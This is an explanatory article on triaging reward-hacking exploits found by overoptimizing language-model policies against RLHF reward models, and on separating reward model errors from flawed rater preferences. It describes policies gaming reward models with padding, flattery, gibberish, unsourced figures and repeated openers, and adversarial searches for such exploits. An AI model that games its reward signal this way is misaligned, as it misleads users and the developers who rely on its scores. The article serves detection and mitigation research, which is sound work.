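# Triage of Exploits Found by Overoptimizing Against a Reward Model

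## From an overoptimized policy to a list of exploits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their responses. People cannot judge every response produced in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on a set of human choices between responses and use its scores instead. Training then changes the language model, called the "policy", in whatever way raises the reward model's scores.

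If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. For example, they may become padded or flattering, or all start with the same word. An *exploit* is any describable kind of output that the reward model scores higher than its quality deserves. Researchers sometimes train a throwaway policy much harder than they would train a real one so that they can find exploits and list them. Triage means deciding where each exploit on the list comes from, how much it matters and what to do about it. No published procedure appears to cover all of triage, but its parts can be found in separate studies that had other purposes.

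### Preference pairs and scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. A hired rater, a user of a product, or an AI model standing in for them sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. The dataset stores the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but usually not the reason for the choice. These stored choices are the *recorded preferences*.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things by paired comparison. Each response has a score r, and the chance that a rater picks response A over response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

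P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 2 would give A an 88% chance, and a gap of 0 would give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Developers train the reward model by adjusting it until the gaps between its scores fit the recorded choices. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard loss as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice, averaged over all pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

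The policy's training objective then has two terms:

maximize (expected score) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, the model from which training starts. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is than it was under the reference policy. If a typical response is now about 150 times as probable as before, the divergence is about 5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. A larger β means weaker optimization, and when β is zero, training optimizes only the reward model's score.

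### Gold scores and proxy scores

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI, is the classic measurement of what happens under hard optimization against a reward model. Measuring this with people would have required a great many human labels, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, keeping a tenth of the pairs for validation. They then optimized against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

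They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n involves no training at all: draw n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the reference policy follows from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. The alternative was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights step by step. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score fitted these curves:

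- best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance (four times the divergence) the gold score is back where it started. The best-of-n formula came from data up to n = 1,000 and then held in a new test up to n = 60,000, which is better support than most curve fits get. The reinforcement learning formula is a looser description, and the paper acknowledges that its slope is infinite at the origin.

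Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the fall came later and more gently. More preference data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since proposed one, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Under this law, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore increase the safe divergence by only about 2.3 nats.

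In the setup of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty acted much like stopping the run early. It made the policy settle at a shorter distance from the initial policy but did not improve the gold score reached at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

One of their illustrations of why the curve turns is answer length. If longer answers in the comparison data are mostly better, the proxy can learn to treat length itself as a mark of quality, and the policy then produces answers longer than any that were compared. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from his course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy scores well on fresh prompts too, but the score no longer measures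 what people wanted.

The gold model's labels are right by definition, and this limits what the experiment can teach about triage. Every exploit in it is an error of the proxy. One of the paper's own sample questions shows how odd that can get. To the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, and the gold model gave it 0.55. A human reader would call that a worse answer. Within the experiment it is a better one, and no exploit has occurred. (Single questions are noisy, and the paper's claims rest on averages over many.)

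Real raters can be wrong in the same way, so a real exploit can come from either an error in the reward model or a flaw in the preferences it learned. Gao and colleagues list the mismatch between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work. They give the older example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

The rise and fall does occur with human preferences. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy to write a counselor's replies, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' annotations. The reward model's score rose throughout. On MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental health conversations scored from 1 to 6, the policy peaked at 3.69 and had fallen to 3.37 after 200 steps. A language model grades MindEval, so that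 score is also a proxy, but scores from two other grading models showed the same decline. By the end, about 60% of replies to held-out conversations began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. In a parallel run on short stories, nearly every story contained the word "galactic".

### The probing run

A *probing run* produces this kind of damage deliberately. The developer freezes the reward model, sets β to zero or a low value, and trains well past the point where some independent measure of quality peaks. The resulting policy is useful only as a source of exploits. The independent measure can be a benchmark, a panel of readers or a second reward model. Lambert recounts that Anthropic once split its preference data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and optimized against one while scoring with both. A second model trained this way reveals quirks of the first but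 is a poor check on a taste that raters in both halves share.

The closest published example of a plain probing run is a baseline from Bukharin and colleagues. They trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results (150 steps instead of 50 in their synthetic setup, 240 on real data) and counted how often its responses exploited the reward model. Against three leading reward models, human judges confirmed only 18% to 24% of the attempts, in samples of about fifty. Most of the overoptimized responses in the synthetic setup were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A developer who trains for three times too long and reads a hundred responses may find few exploits, which would not show that the reward model is sound.

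The paper's own method searches harder by rewarding a policy for responses that the target reward model scores above the reference policy's average and that another reward model scores very low. Human judges then confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attempts. The exploits differed by reward model. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. A list of exploits therefore applies to only one reward model, and a new version needs a new list. The paper acknowledges that the method misses responses that both reward models overrate. Flaws in human preference are likely to produce such responses, since two models trained on similar raters would both learn them. A list from this kind of search therefore probably leans toward reward model errors rather than flaws in human preference.

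*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also trains a policy to find exploits in a frozen reward model, but it trains a classifier at the same time to recognize them.

The next step is to turn thousands of responses into a list of exploits. Baldo and colleagues offer the most usable method, although they built it to correct a training run in progress. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 responses, two for each of 16 prompts, with labels marking which scored above the average for their prompt. It looks for flaws that the higher-scoring responses have and the lower-scoring ones lack. For each flaw, it writes a short title and a description of one or two sentences, and lists the responses that show it. It must be possible to judge from a single response whether the description applies, and a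 candidate flaw is kept only if there is evidence from at least two prompts. Another pass removes duplicates.

The counseling run gave twenty entries, among them "Stacked multi-part questions" and "Either/or option menu framing". Over 90% of replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone showed at least one of the twenty, and the average reply showed more than four. The list has weaknesses that a triage team would want to fix first. Five entries describe much the same habit, explaining why a technique works or a symptom matters when the patient didn't ask, so counting entries would overstate that problem. Also, a language model judged these habits to be flaws, and the psychologists whose choices trained the reward model may have liked some of them.

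### The catalogue entry

The *catalogue* is the list of exploits in a form that somebody can act on. The title, description, examples and frequency fields have precedents in the work of Baldo and colleagues. The other fields below are a proposal, based on the information needed for later decisions. The example entry, including its numbers, is invented.

| Field | Invented entry | Why triage needs it |
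|---|---|---|
| Title | Unsourced exact figures | Keeps duplicates apart |
| Description | The response backs its advice with an exact percentage or count, names no source, and the prompt asked for no figures | A judge can decide from one response |
| Examples | On keeping basil alive indoors: "A south-facing window raises survival by 43%." Twenty more on file | Reviewers can check the description against real text |
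| Score gain | +1.1 on average, over 200 responses with and without the figures | Shows how strongly the reward model favors the feature |
| Frequency in the reference policy | 2% of responses | Shows how much there is for training to build on |
| Frequency in the probing run | 9% when outside quality peaked, 71% at the end | Separates early exploits from late ones |
| Where it occurs | Health, gardening, personal finance; almost never in code | Bears on harm, and on which data to inspect |
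| Appears together with | Longer responses, bulleted lists | Warns that another feature may be earning the score |
| Run | Reward model version 3, β = 0, three times the best number of steps | Ties the entry to one reward model and one level of pressure |

The score gain here is measured on *matched pairs*, two responses that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the feature under test. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% predicted chance that raters would choose the version with the figures. A developer can check this prediction with human raters.

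Frequency needs its own fields because some exploits can't be seen in a single response. As Baldo and colleagues point out, one reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless. It becomes a problem when a policy opens most of its replies that way, and a rater comparing two individual replies would not notice the pattern.

There is fairly direct evidence for recording how often the reference policy produces each pattern, which is easy to leave out. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained small policies on math problems with a language model as the judge of correctness. In all 12 main runs where a policy came to exploit the judge, they correctly predicted the first exploit by multiplying how often the starting policy produced a pattern by how often the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploit in 6 of the 12. The exact rule may not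 carry over to reward models trained on preferences, because these differ from a judge of math answers and because the researchers planted the patterns in the starting policy themselves. The starting frequency should still matter, since training can only reinforce what the policy sometimes produces.

Triage means deciding, for each entry, whose fault the exploit is, how urgent it is and which remedy fits. For the invented figures, fault depends on whether raters do pick the response with the made-up percentage. Urgency depends on whether a *production run*, the run whose policy people will use, would optimize far enough to produce the exploit, and on how the false numbers would affect a reader who believed them. The candidate remedies are to relabel the preference data, retrain the reward model, penalize the behavior directly, or accept it. Published studies address these questions separately,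 using different reward models and different exploits, and no study appears to have answered all of them for a single catalogue.

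## Reward model error versus flawed rater preferences

In the invented catalogue entry on unsourced figures, the reward model gives about 1.1 extra points to a response that contains a made-up percentage. The developer doesn't want such percentages, but the entry leaves open whether the raters did. Finding out takes three numbers for the same pair of responses, where A has the feature and B lacks it:

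- m, the reward model's gap: A's score minus B's score.
- h, the raters' gap: the log-odds that someone from the pool that labeled the data would pick A over B.
- s, the standard's gap: the log-odds that a judge applying the *intended standard* would pick A over B. The intended standard is the developer's own yardstick for responses, such as a written behavior policy, correct answers or careful expert judgment.

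Log-odds are the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model they equal a score gap, so the three numbers share a unit, and the reward model's departure from the standard splits in two:

m − s = (m − h) + (h − s)

Here m − h is the *reward model error*, and h − s is the *preference flaw*, which a reward model reproduces when it accurately learns its raters' preferences. The equation is an identity, since it only subtracts h and adds it back. No published study appears to state the split in this form, though several measure one of the two terms.

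Suppose experts would pick the response with the made-up percentage 20% of the time. Then s is −1.4 and the total departure is 2.5. If raters would pick it 60% of the time, h is 0.4, the reward model error is 0.7 and the preference flaw is 1.8, so most of the departure comes from the raters' preferences. If raters would pick it only 25% of the time, h is −1.1, the error is 2.2 and the flaw is 0.3. The reward model's scores are the same in both cases, so studying the reward model alone can't distinguish them.

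The two parts can also have opposite signs. If raters prefer flattery and the reward model fails to learn this, the reward model is in error, but the error helps the developer because a more accurate reward model would produce a worse policy.

The definition of h refers to the raters who made the original labels, under the conditions they worked in at the time. If a developer tests an exploit on a new panel with better pay and more time, any effect of haste on the original labels will look like reward model error, because the new raters were less rushed.

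### Why the split uses score differences

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores, so all the scores for one prompt can shift up or down together without changing how well they fit the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Such functions predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy under a KL penalty. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times e^(score/β). Adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt multiplies all those terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

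Score gaps reflect the raters' preferences only when the responses answer the same prompt. A score of 6 for a gardening answer and 2 for a medical answer therefore does not show which is better.

The size of a gap is less certain than its direction, so a developer with a few dozen votes can trust the sign of h more than its exact value. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. If 60% of raters pick A, the split indicates how far apart the two responses are, whereas a unanimous vote gives only their order, and the log-odds are infinite. They warn that sizes inferred from votes depend heavily on the assumed form of the noise.

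A catalogue entry covers many pairs, so the gaps also have to be averaged, and the average can mislead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) averages the raters' log-odds over pairs in which one response agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. If raters pick the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in the tenth, their average log-odds are about −0.1, even though they lean toward agreement in most of the pairs. An entry with that pattern probably describes two behaviors, and the developer should split it before deciding whether the reward model or the raters are at fault.

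### Causes of reward model error

*Spurious correlation* is the most familiar cause. Raters choose a response for one reason, and the reward model learns to reward a feature that accompanied it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public collection of preference data behind many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the share was 54.4%. Perhaps the answers with lists were also more complete, and raters would have chosen them as plain prose too. A reward model trained only on the choices can learn to reward the list itself. These percentages make that explanation plausible but don't prove it, and the imbalance for jargon is slight.

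Error can also arise when the data fit several reward functions equally well, a problem known as *partial identifiability*. For example, if the response that cites a source is also the longer one in every pair, a reward function that favors citations and one that favors length will fit the recorded choices equally well. Training picks one of them, or a blend, for reasons unrelated to the raters. Skalse and colleagues work out how much ambiguity each type of data leaves in idealized decision tasks, and some remains even with infinite data. In the citation example, more pairs of the same kind would not help, but the ambiguity could be reduced by comparing short responses that cite a source with long ones that don't.

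In the extreme case, a policy produces text unlike anything in the comparisons, so the reward model must extrapolate and the raters' choices no longer constrain the score. Skalse and colleagues write that when a task's reachable states differ greatly from those in training, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize one way rather than another. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate. A probing run weakens or removes the penalty, so its later exploits are likely to include many extrapolation errors.

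### Causes of flawed preferences

The best-documented flaw in rater preferences is a bias toward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, over a correct one. Raters who can't check a claim may instead judge it by how confident it sounds.

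Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement with a false belief. A rater may find the agreeing response kinder or more supportive without sharing the belief. Or the rater may hold the same misconception and so choose the response that seems true.

They show mathematically how such a lean gets into the reward model. With unlimited data and a Bradley-Terry model that can represent the raters' choices, the reward model's average reward gap is positive exactly when the raters' average log-odds are positive. If the fit is imperfect, a strong enough lean still gets through. For example, if the true and fitted choice probabilities stay between 10% and 90% and differ by two percentage points on average, their bound implies that any average lean above 0.22 in log-odds tilts the reward model the same way. Raters who pick the agreeing response about 56% of the time already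 exceed that threshold.

From this analysis they conclude that sycophancy is a feature of the preference distribution and not a failure of reward modeling. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. Their theory assumes away most sources of reward model error. In their experiment, they took prompts in which the user suggests something false, had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. No raters judged these answers, so the experiment measures m but not h. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of human choices is better evidence that raters' preferences are partly responsible for sycophancy.

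An exploit that pads answers could come from reward model error or from flawed rater preferences, and its catalogue entry would be the same either way. If raters choose longer answers because they contain more, a reward model that favors padding is in error. But if raters choose padded answers because they look thorough, the reward model has learned the raters' flaw.

Working conditions may also distort rater preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long strain or distressing material changes what raters reward. Suppose rested raters pick an emotionally validating reply 50% of the time, strained raters pick it 70% of the time, and strained raters make 40% of the labels. The dataset will then favor validation 58% of the time, however large it grows. If all the raters work under the same conditions, they will agree with each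 other, so measuring agreement won't reveal the problem. The paper presents a hypothesis and an audit plan but no results yet. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is less about preference ranking.

Poor instructions can produce flawed preferences even when raters are rested and careful. If the guidelines ask for the more helpful answer and say nothing about checking facts, a rater who follows them exactly may choose an answer with an invented percentage.

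Some classifications of failures don't separate reward model error from flawed rater preferences. The survey *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* sorts failures into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization. A clear, widely shared preference for flattery doesn't obviously fit any of these categories, because it isn't ambiguous and the reward model may have learned it perfectly.

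### Four hard cases

The gaps in this table are invented, but the situations are realistic.

| Case | m | h | s | Reward model error | Preference flaw | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense text with a high score | +2.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | Reward model error |
| Flattery that raters like | +1.0 | +0.9 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | Flawed preference |
| Lists that raters and the standard both favor | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | No fault |
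| A reply that opens with "Okay" | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | No single comparison is wrong |

**Nonsense text.** The long responses with gibberish in the middle that Bukharin and colleagues found are exploits of this kind. The original raters probably never saw anything like them, so h describes what they would choose if they did. This causes little difficulty because almost any reader would reject the gibberish.

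Deciding whether flattery reflects reward model error or flawed rater preferences requires a standard for when agreement is wrong, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. The benchmark in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each user claim by its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, so that a grader can tell appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting. A catalogue entry titled "Agrees with a false factual claim" is narrow enough to triage, unlike one titled "Agrees with the user".

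**Lists.** The high score is deserved here, so the entry should be removed from the catalogue. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models and human voters agreed more about lists than about the other four features they tested, so such entries will turn up. But agreeing on direction isn't quite enough, because the reward model can still favor lists too much. If m were 3.0 and h stayed at 0.6, it would overvalue lists by 2.4 points. A list with a factual mistake that lowers its score by 2 points could then still outscore a response that has neither the list nor the mistake.

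No rater or expert would object to a single reply that opens with "Okay". The harm that Baldo and colleagues describe comes only from repeating it across replies. Training adds up the scores of individual replies, and no reply's score depends on the others. The split is therefore near zero for every pair, even as the collection of replies gets worse.

To tell whether the reward model or the raters' preferences are at fault, a developer could show raters ten replies from each of two policies and ask which set they prefer. If they reject the repetitive set but the reward model's total score favors it, the disagreement counts as reward model error, although the cause is the decision to score replies one at a time. Relabeling individual pairs would not reveal this error, because the labels on those pairs were correct.

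### Can choices show that a preference is flawed?

One serious objection to calling any preference flawed is that choices alone can't separate what people value from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which holds the person's values, and a "planner", which turns those values into behavior and contains all the person's skill and bias.

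1. An observer sees only behavior. To make the task as easy as possible, assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.
2. Behavior is the joint product of values and planner, and the observer sees neither separately.
3. For any values and any behavior, some planner connects them. The proof is trivial, because a planner may ignore the values and always produce the observed behavior.
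4. Behavior therefore rules out no values at all. Someone who acts on the wrong guess risks at least half of the greatest loss that any guess could cause.
5. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some of the simplest are absurd. In one, the person values nothing and acts by rote. In another, the person values exactly whatever they happen to do. And any sensible explanation has a mirror image, nearly as simple, in which the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.
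6. To pick the sensible explanation, the observer must add "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Behavior can't supply these.

Flattery illustrates the objection. When raters choose a flattering reply, they may value flattery and be choosing well, or they may value accuracy and be swayed by the warm tone. Another ten thousand votes would fit both explanations equally well. Interviews wouldn't settle the question either, because what raters say about their choices is more behavior that needs interpreting.

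Some steps are more secure than others. The third is beyond dispute. The fifth measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. That length depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, but they offer this as a conjecture. A critic who rejects the fifth step would still have to answer the fourth, which doesn't depend on it.

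Triage doesn't require discovering what raters value. Reward model error is a mismatch between the reward model's predictions and the raters' choices, both of which are observable. Rater preferences are flawed when the raters' choices depart from a standard set by the developer, which doesn't imply that the raters secretly wanted something else. For example, if raters reward invented percentages and a policy forbids them, the developer can report the conflict, but the votes give no grounds for claiming that the raters would want the policy enforced.

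This reply accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion and openly treats the intended standard as a normative assumption. That assumption is easy to accept for arithmetic or dates, since hardly anyone wants wrong answers. It is harder to accept when the standard is expert judgment, because the experts' judgments are choices too, and the same question arises about them. Somebody has to decide whose judgment to trust, and separating reward model error from flawed rater preferences doesn't settle that.

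### When raters or standards disagree

So far h has stood for "the raters" as if they were one person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when raters differ. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions applied. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, an ordinary reward model ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average share of votes against the alternatives.

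A reward model that ranks responses by their average share of votes can contradict a majority. Suppose six raters in ten rank three responses A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so its average share is 60%. B takes 40% against A and 100% against C, which averages 70%. The reward model will therefore score B above A, although most raters prefer A. By the definition this is reward model error, yet the training worked perfectly, and more data would not change the result because one score per response can't reproduce those votes.

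Disagreement among raters also makes it harder to say whether their preferences are flawed. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college admissions that learns from its customers' choices. Most customers come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information annoys 80% of customers, a loss of 1 unit each, and is worth 10 units to each of the others. Its average value is 1.2 units per customer, but 80% of customers prefer answers without it, so the reward model learns to score answers that include it 1.4 lower than answers that leave it out.

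If the standard is average benefit to students, the flaw here comes from whom the company asked and from counting a strong need the same as a mild annoyance. There is no reward model error, and no customer made a mistake. Asking the same customers to relabel the data would give the same result. A preference flaw can therefore come from bias within raters, the choice of raters, or the way votes are combined. A triage note should record which, because better instructions fix only some of these.

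Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover average benefit. Such methods work when disagreement is noise of the same kind for every response, but can fail when disagreement concentrates on particular responses. They don't conclude that stronger preferences should always prevail, since giving extra weight to a minority's most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

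One method for detecting hidden context has the reward model output a range of possible scores for each response. These ranges are used to calculate r², the share of variation in scores that the text itself accounts for. In an Anthropic dataset, half of the labels mark the more helpful response and half the more harmless one. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two together. A low r² is a sign that something outside the text is influencing raters' choices, but it doesn't identify what.

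The same dataset shows how conflicting standards can affect a reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% when trained on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% when trained on both. Every label may have been correct under its own instructions, but the data included no rule for which instructions take priority when they conflict. In another version of the method, scoring each response near the bottom of its range cut the rate to 13.4%, in effect giving the harmlessness labels priority when the two conflict.

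A developer with more than one standard can calculate s under each. If raters reward invented percentages and both the accuracy policy and the style guide oppose them, any conflict between the two standards doesn't matter for that entry. If one standard favors a feature and the other opposes it, further measurement won't settle whether the preference is flawed, and someone with authority over the standards has to choose between them. Expert judgment doesn't always resolve the question. Baldo and colleagues cite a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly when rating language model responses, even with a shared and calibrated rubric.

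### Labels from AI models and from users

When an AI model replaces the human raters, h becomes the log-odds that this model picks A. Reward model error is then easy to measure, because the developer can run the labeling model on any new pair. If the AI labels are meant to imitate people's judgment, the split needs another term for the gap between the AI labeler and people.

AI labelers can favor flattery much more than human raters do. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between a plain reply and a gushing one, the models picked the gushing reply about 75% to 85% of the time, while human voters were about evenly split. Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human raters with explicit rules and AI oversight, to avoid inheriting human bias. On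 this evidence, though, an AI labeler can be more biased toward flattery than the people it replaces, so a developer should test it as a rater before relying on it.

A user's thumbs-up rates one reply without comparing it to another. Users who ask easy questions may click it more often, and some people click it more readily than others, so a raw approval rate depends on the prompt and the user as well as the quality of the reply. To estimate h, the developer needs approval rates for two kinds of reply to similar prompts from similar users, ideally with the kind of reply assigned at random.

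Users also know what they were trying to do, while a hired rater has to guess. But users judge answers to their own questions, which often contain their beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from users produce more sycophantic reward models than labels from independent raters, because a user who holds a misconception will tend to approve of a reply that shares it. They did not test this, but they cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI attributed regressions in behavior to giving short-term preference signals too much weight. A developer could test the conjecture by having independent raters judge a sample of the replies that users rated, then checking whether the two groups differ most where the user's message contained a false claim.

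## Testing which of the two an exploit reflects

To determine whether an exploit comes from the reward model or its raters, a developer needs three evaluations of the same responses: one by the reward model (m), one by the raters (h) and one against the intended standard (s). The following test collects all three.

1. Choose prompts on which the exploit could occur and write a matched pair of responses to each, one with the feature and one without.
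2. Read a sample of the pairs to check that the feature changed and little else did.
3. Score both responses with the reward model.
4. Show the pairs in random order to people from the pool that labeled the training data, under the original instructions, and let them vote for either response or a tie.
5. Have judges who apply the intended standard decide a random subset of the pairs, without seeing the scores or the votes.

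Bharadwaj and colleagues carried out the rewriting, scoring and voting steps for five features. The fifth step and the rules below for turning the results into a verdict are a proposal built on their work.

### Writing the pairs

A language model usually writes the pairs by editing existing responses, and it rarely changes only what it was told to change. For example, a model told to remove the percentages from an answer about basil may also fix a clumsy sentence, and the score gap then reflects both edits.

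Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. Write Re(y, 1) for the rewriter's version of response y with the feature, Re(y, 0) for its version without, and R for the reward model's score. The effect of the feature on one response is then:

- if the original lacks the feature: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))
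- if the original has it: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

Neither formula includes the original response. Each compares two rewritten texts, so both texts should have the same incidental polish from the rewriter, and averaging the effects cancels it out.

Reber and colleagues tested this on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also fixed the typos. One misspelled review scored −7.6, its rewrite with a consonant opening scored −5.6, and the rewrite back to a vowel opening scored −5.6 again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as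 the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The proof that the method is unbiased needs two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Length strains the first assumption, because a model that lengthens an answer tends to pad it, while a model that shortens one may drop a fact. Vagueness strains it too. The prompt that Bharadwaj and colleagues used to remove vagueness asks for more depth on the most relevant point, so the two responses differ in content as well as in vagueness. (Their appendix also prints the prompt for removing flattery where the prompt for removing lists should be. This is probably a copying slip, but it's the sort of thing that reading a sample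 of pairs would catch.)

Adding a feature can also change the score by a different amount than removing it, so Reber and colleagues report separate averages for responses that originally had the feature and responses that lacked it. For an exploit, the average for responses that lacked the feature matters more, because training adds it to responses that would otherwise not have it.

### Skew, miscalibration and the verdict

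Bharadwaj and colleagues summarize the results with two rates. For N matched pairs, let a_i be 1 if the reward model gives the response with the feature the higher score in pair i, and 0 otherwise. Let b_i be 1 if the human majority prefers that response, and 0 otherwise.

- skew = (1/N) Σ a_i
- miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |a_i − b_i|

*Skew* is the share of pairs in which the response with the feature wins, and replacing a_i with b_i gives the human skew. The *miscalibration rate* is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree. If the reward model prefers the answer with invented percentages in 80 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in 60, the miscalibration rate is at least 20%. It is higher if people prefer the answer with percentages in some pairs where the reward model prefers the other answer.

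Under this definition, a pair with a tied vote counts as a vote for the plain response. A developer who expects many ties should leave tied pairs out of both rates.

The verdict depends on which way each of the three judgments leans:

| Reward model | Raters | Intended standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the feature | Oppose it | Opposes it | Reward model error |
| Favors it | Favor it | Opposes it | Faithful modeling of a flawed preference |
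| Favors it | Evenly split | Opposes it | Some of each: the raters don't enforce the standard, and the reward model goes further than they do |
| Favors it | Favor it | Favors it | No fault, unless the score gap is much larger than the votes justify |
| Favors it | Oppose it | Favors it | Reward model error that happens to help |
| Indifferent | Any | Any | Something else earned the score, so the catalogue entry needs a new description |

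The last row is easy to overlook. A probing run may produce invented percentages only because they come with longer answers. If so, matched pairs of equal length will show no effect.

### Results for five features

Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 short questions each for lists, jargon and length from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used 100 research questions about natural language processing, 22 of them generated. They scored the pairs with four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection, and collected three human votes on each pair.

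The first four columns of figures below come from their paper, except the limit for length, which follows from the five-feature average of 39.4%. The last column is calculated from their rater agreement, as explained below.

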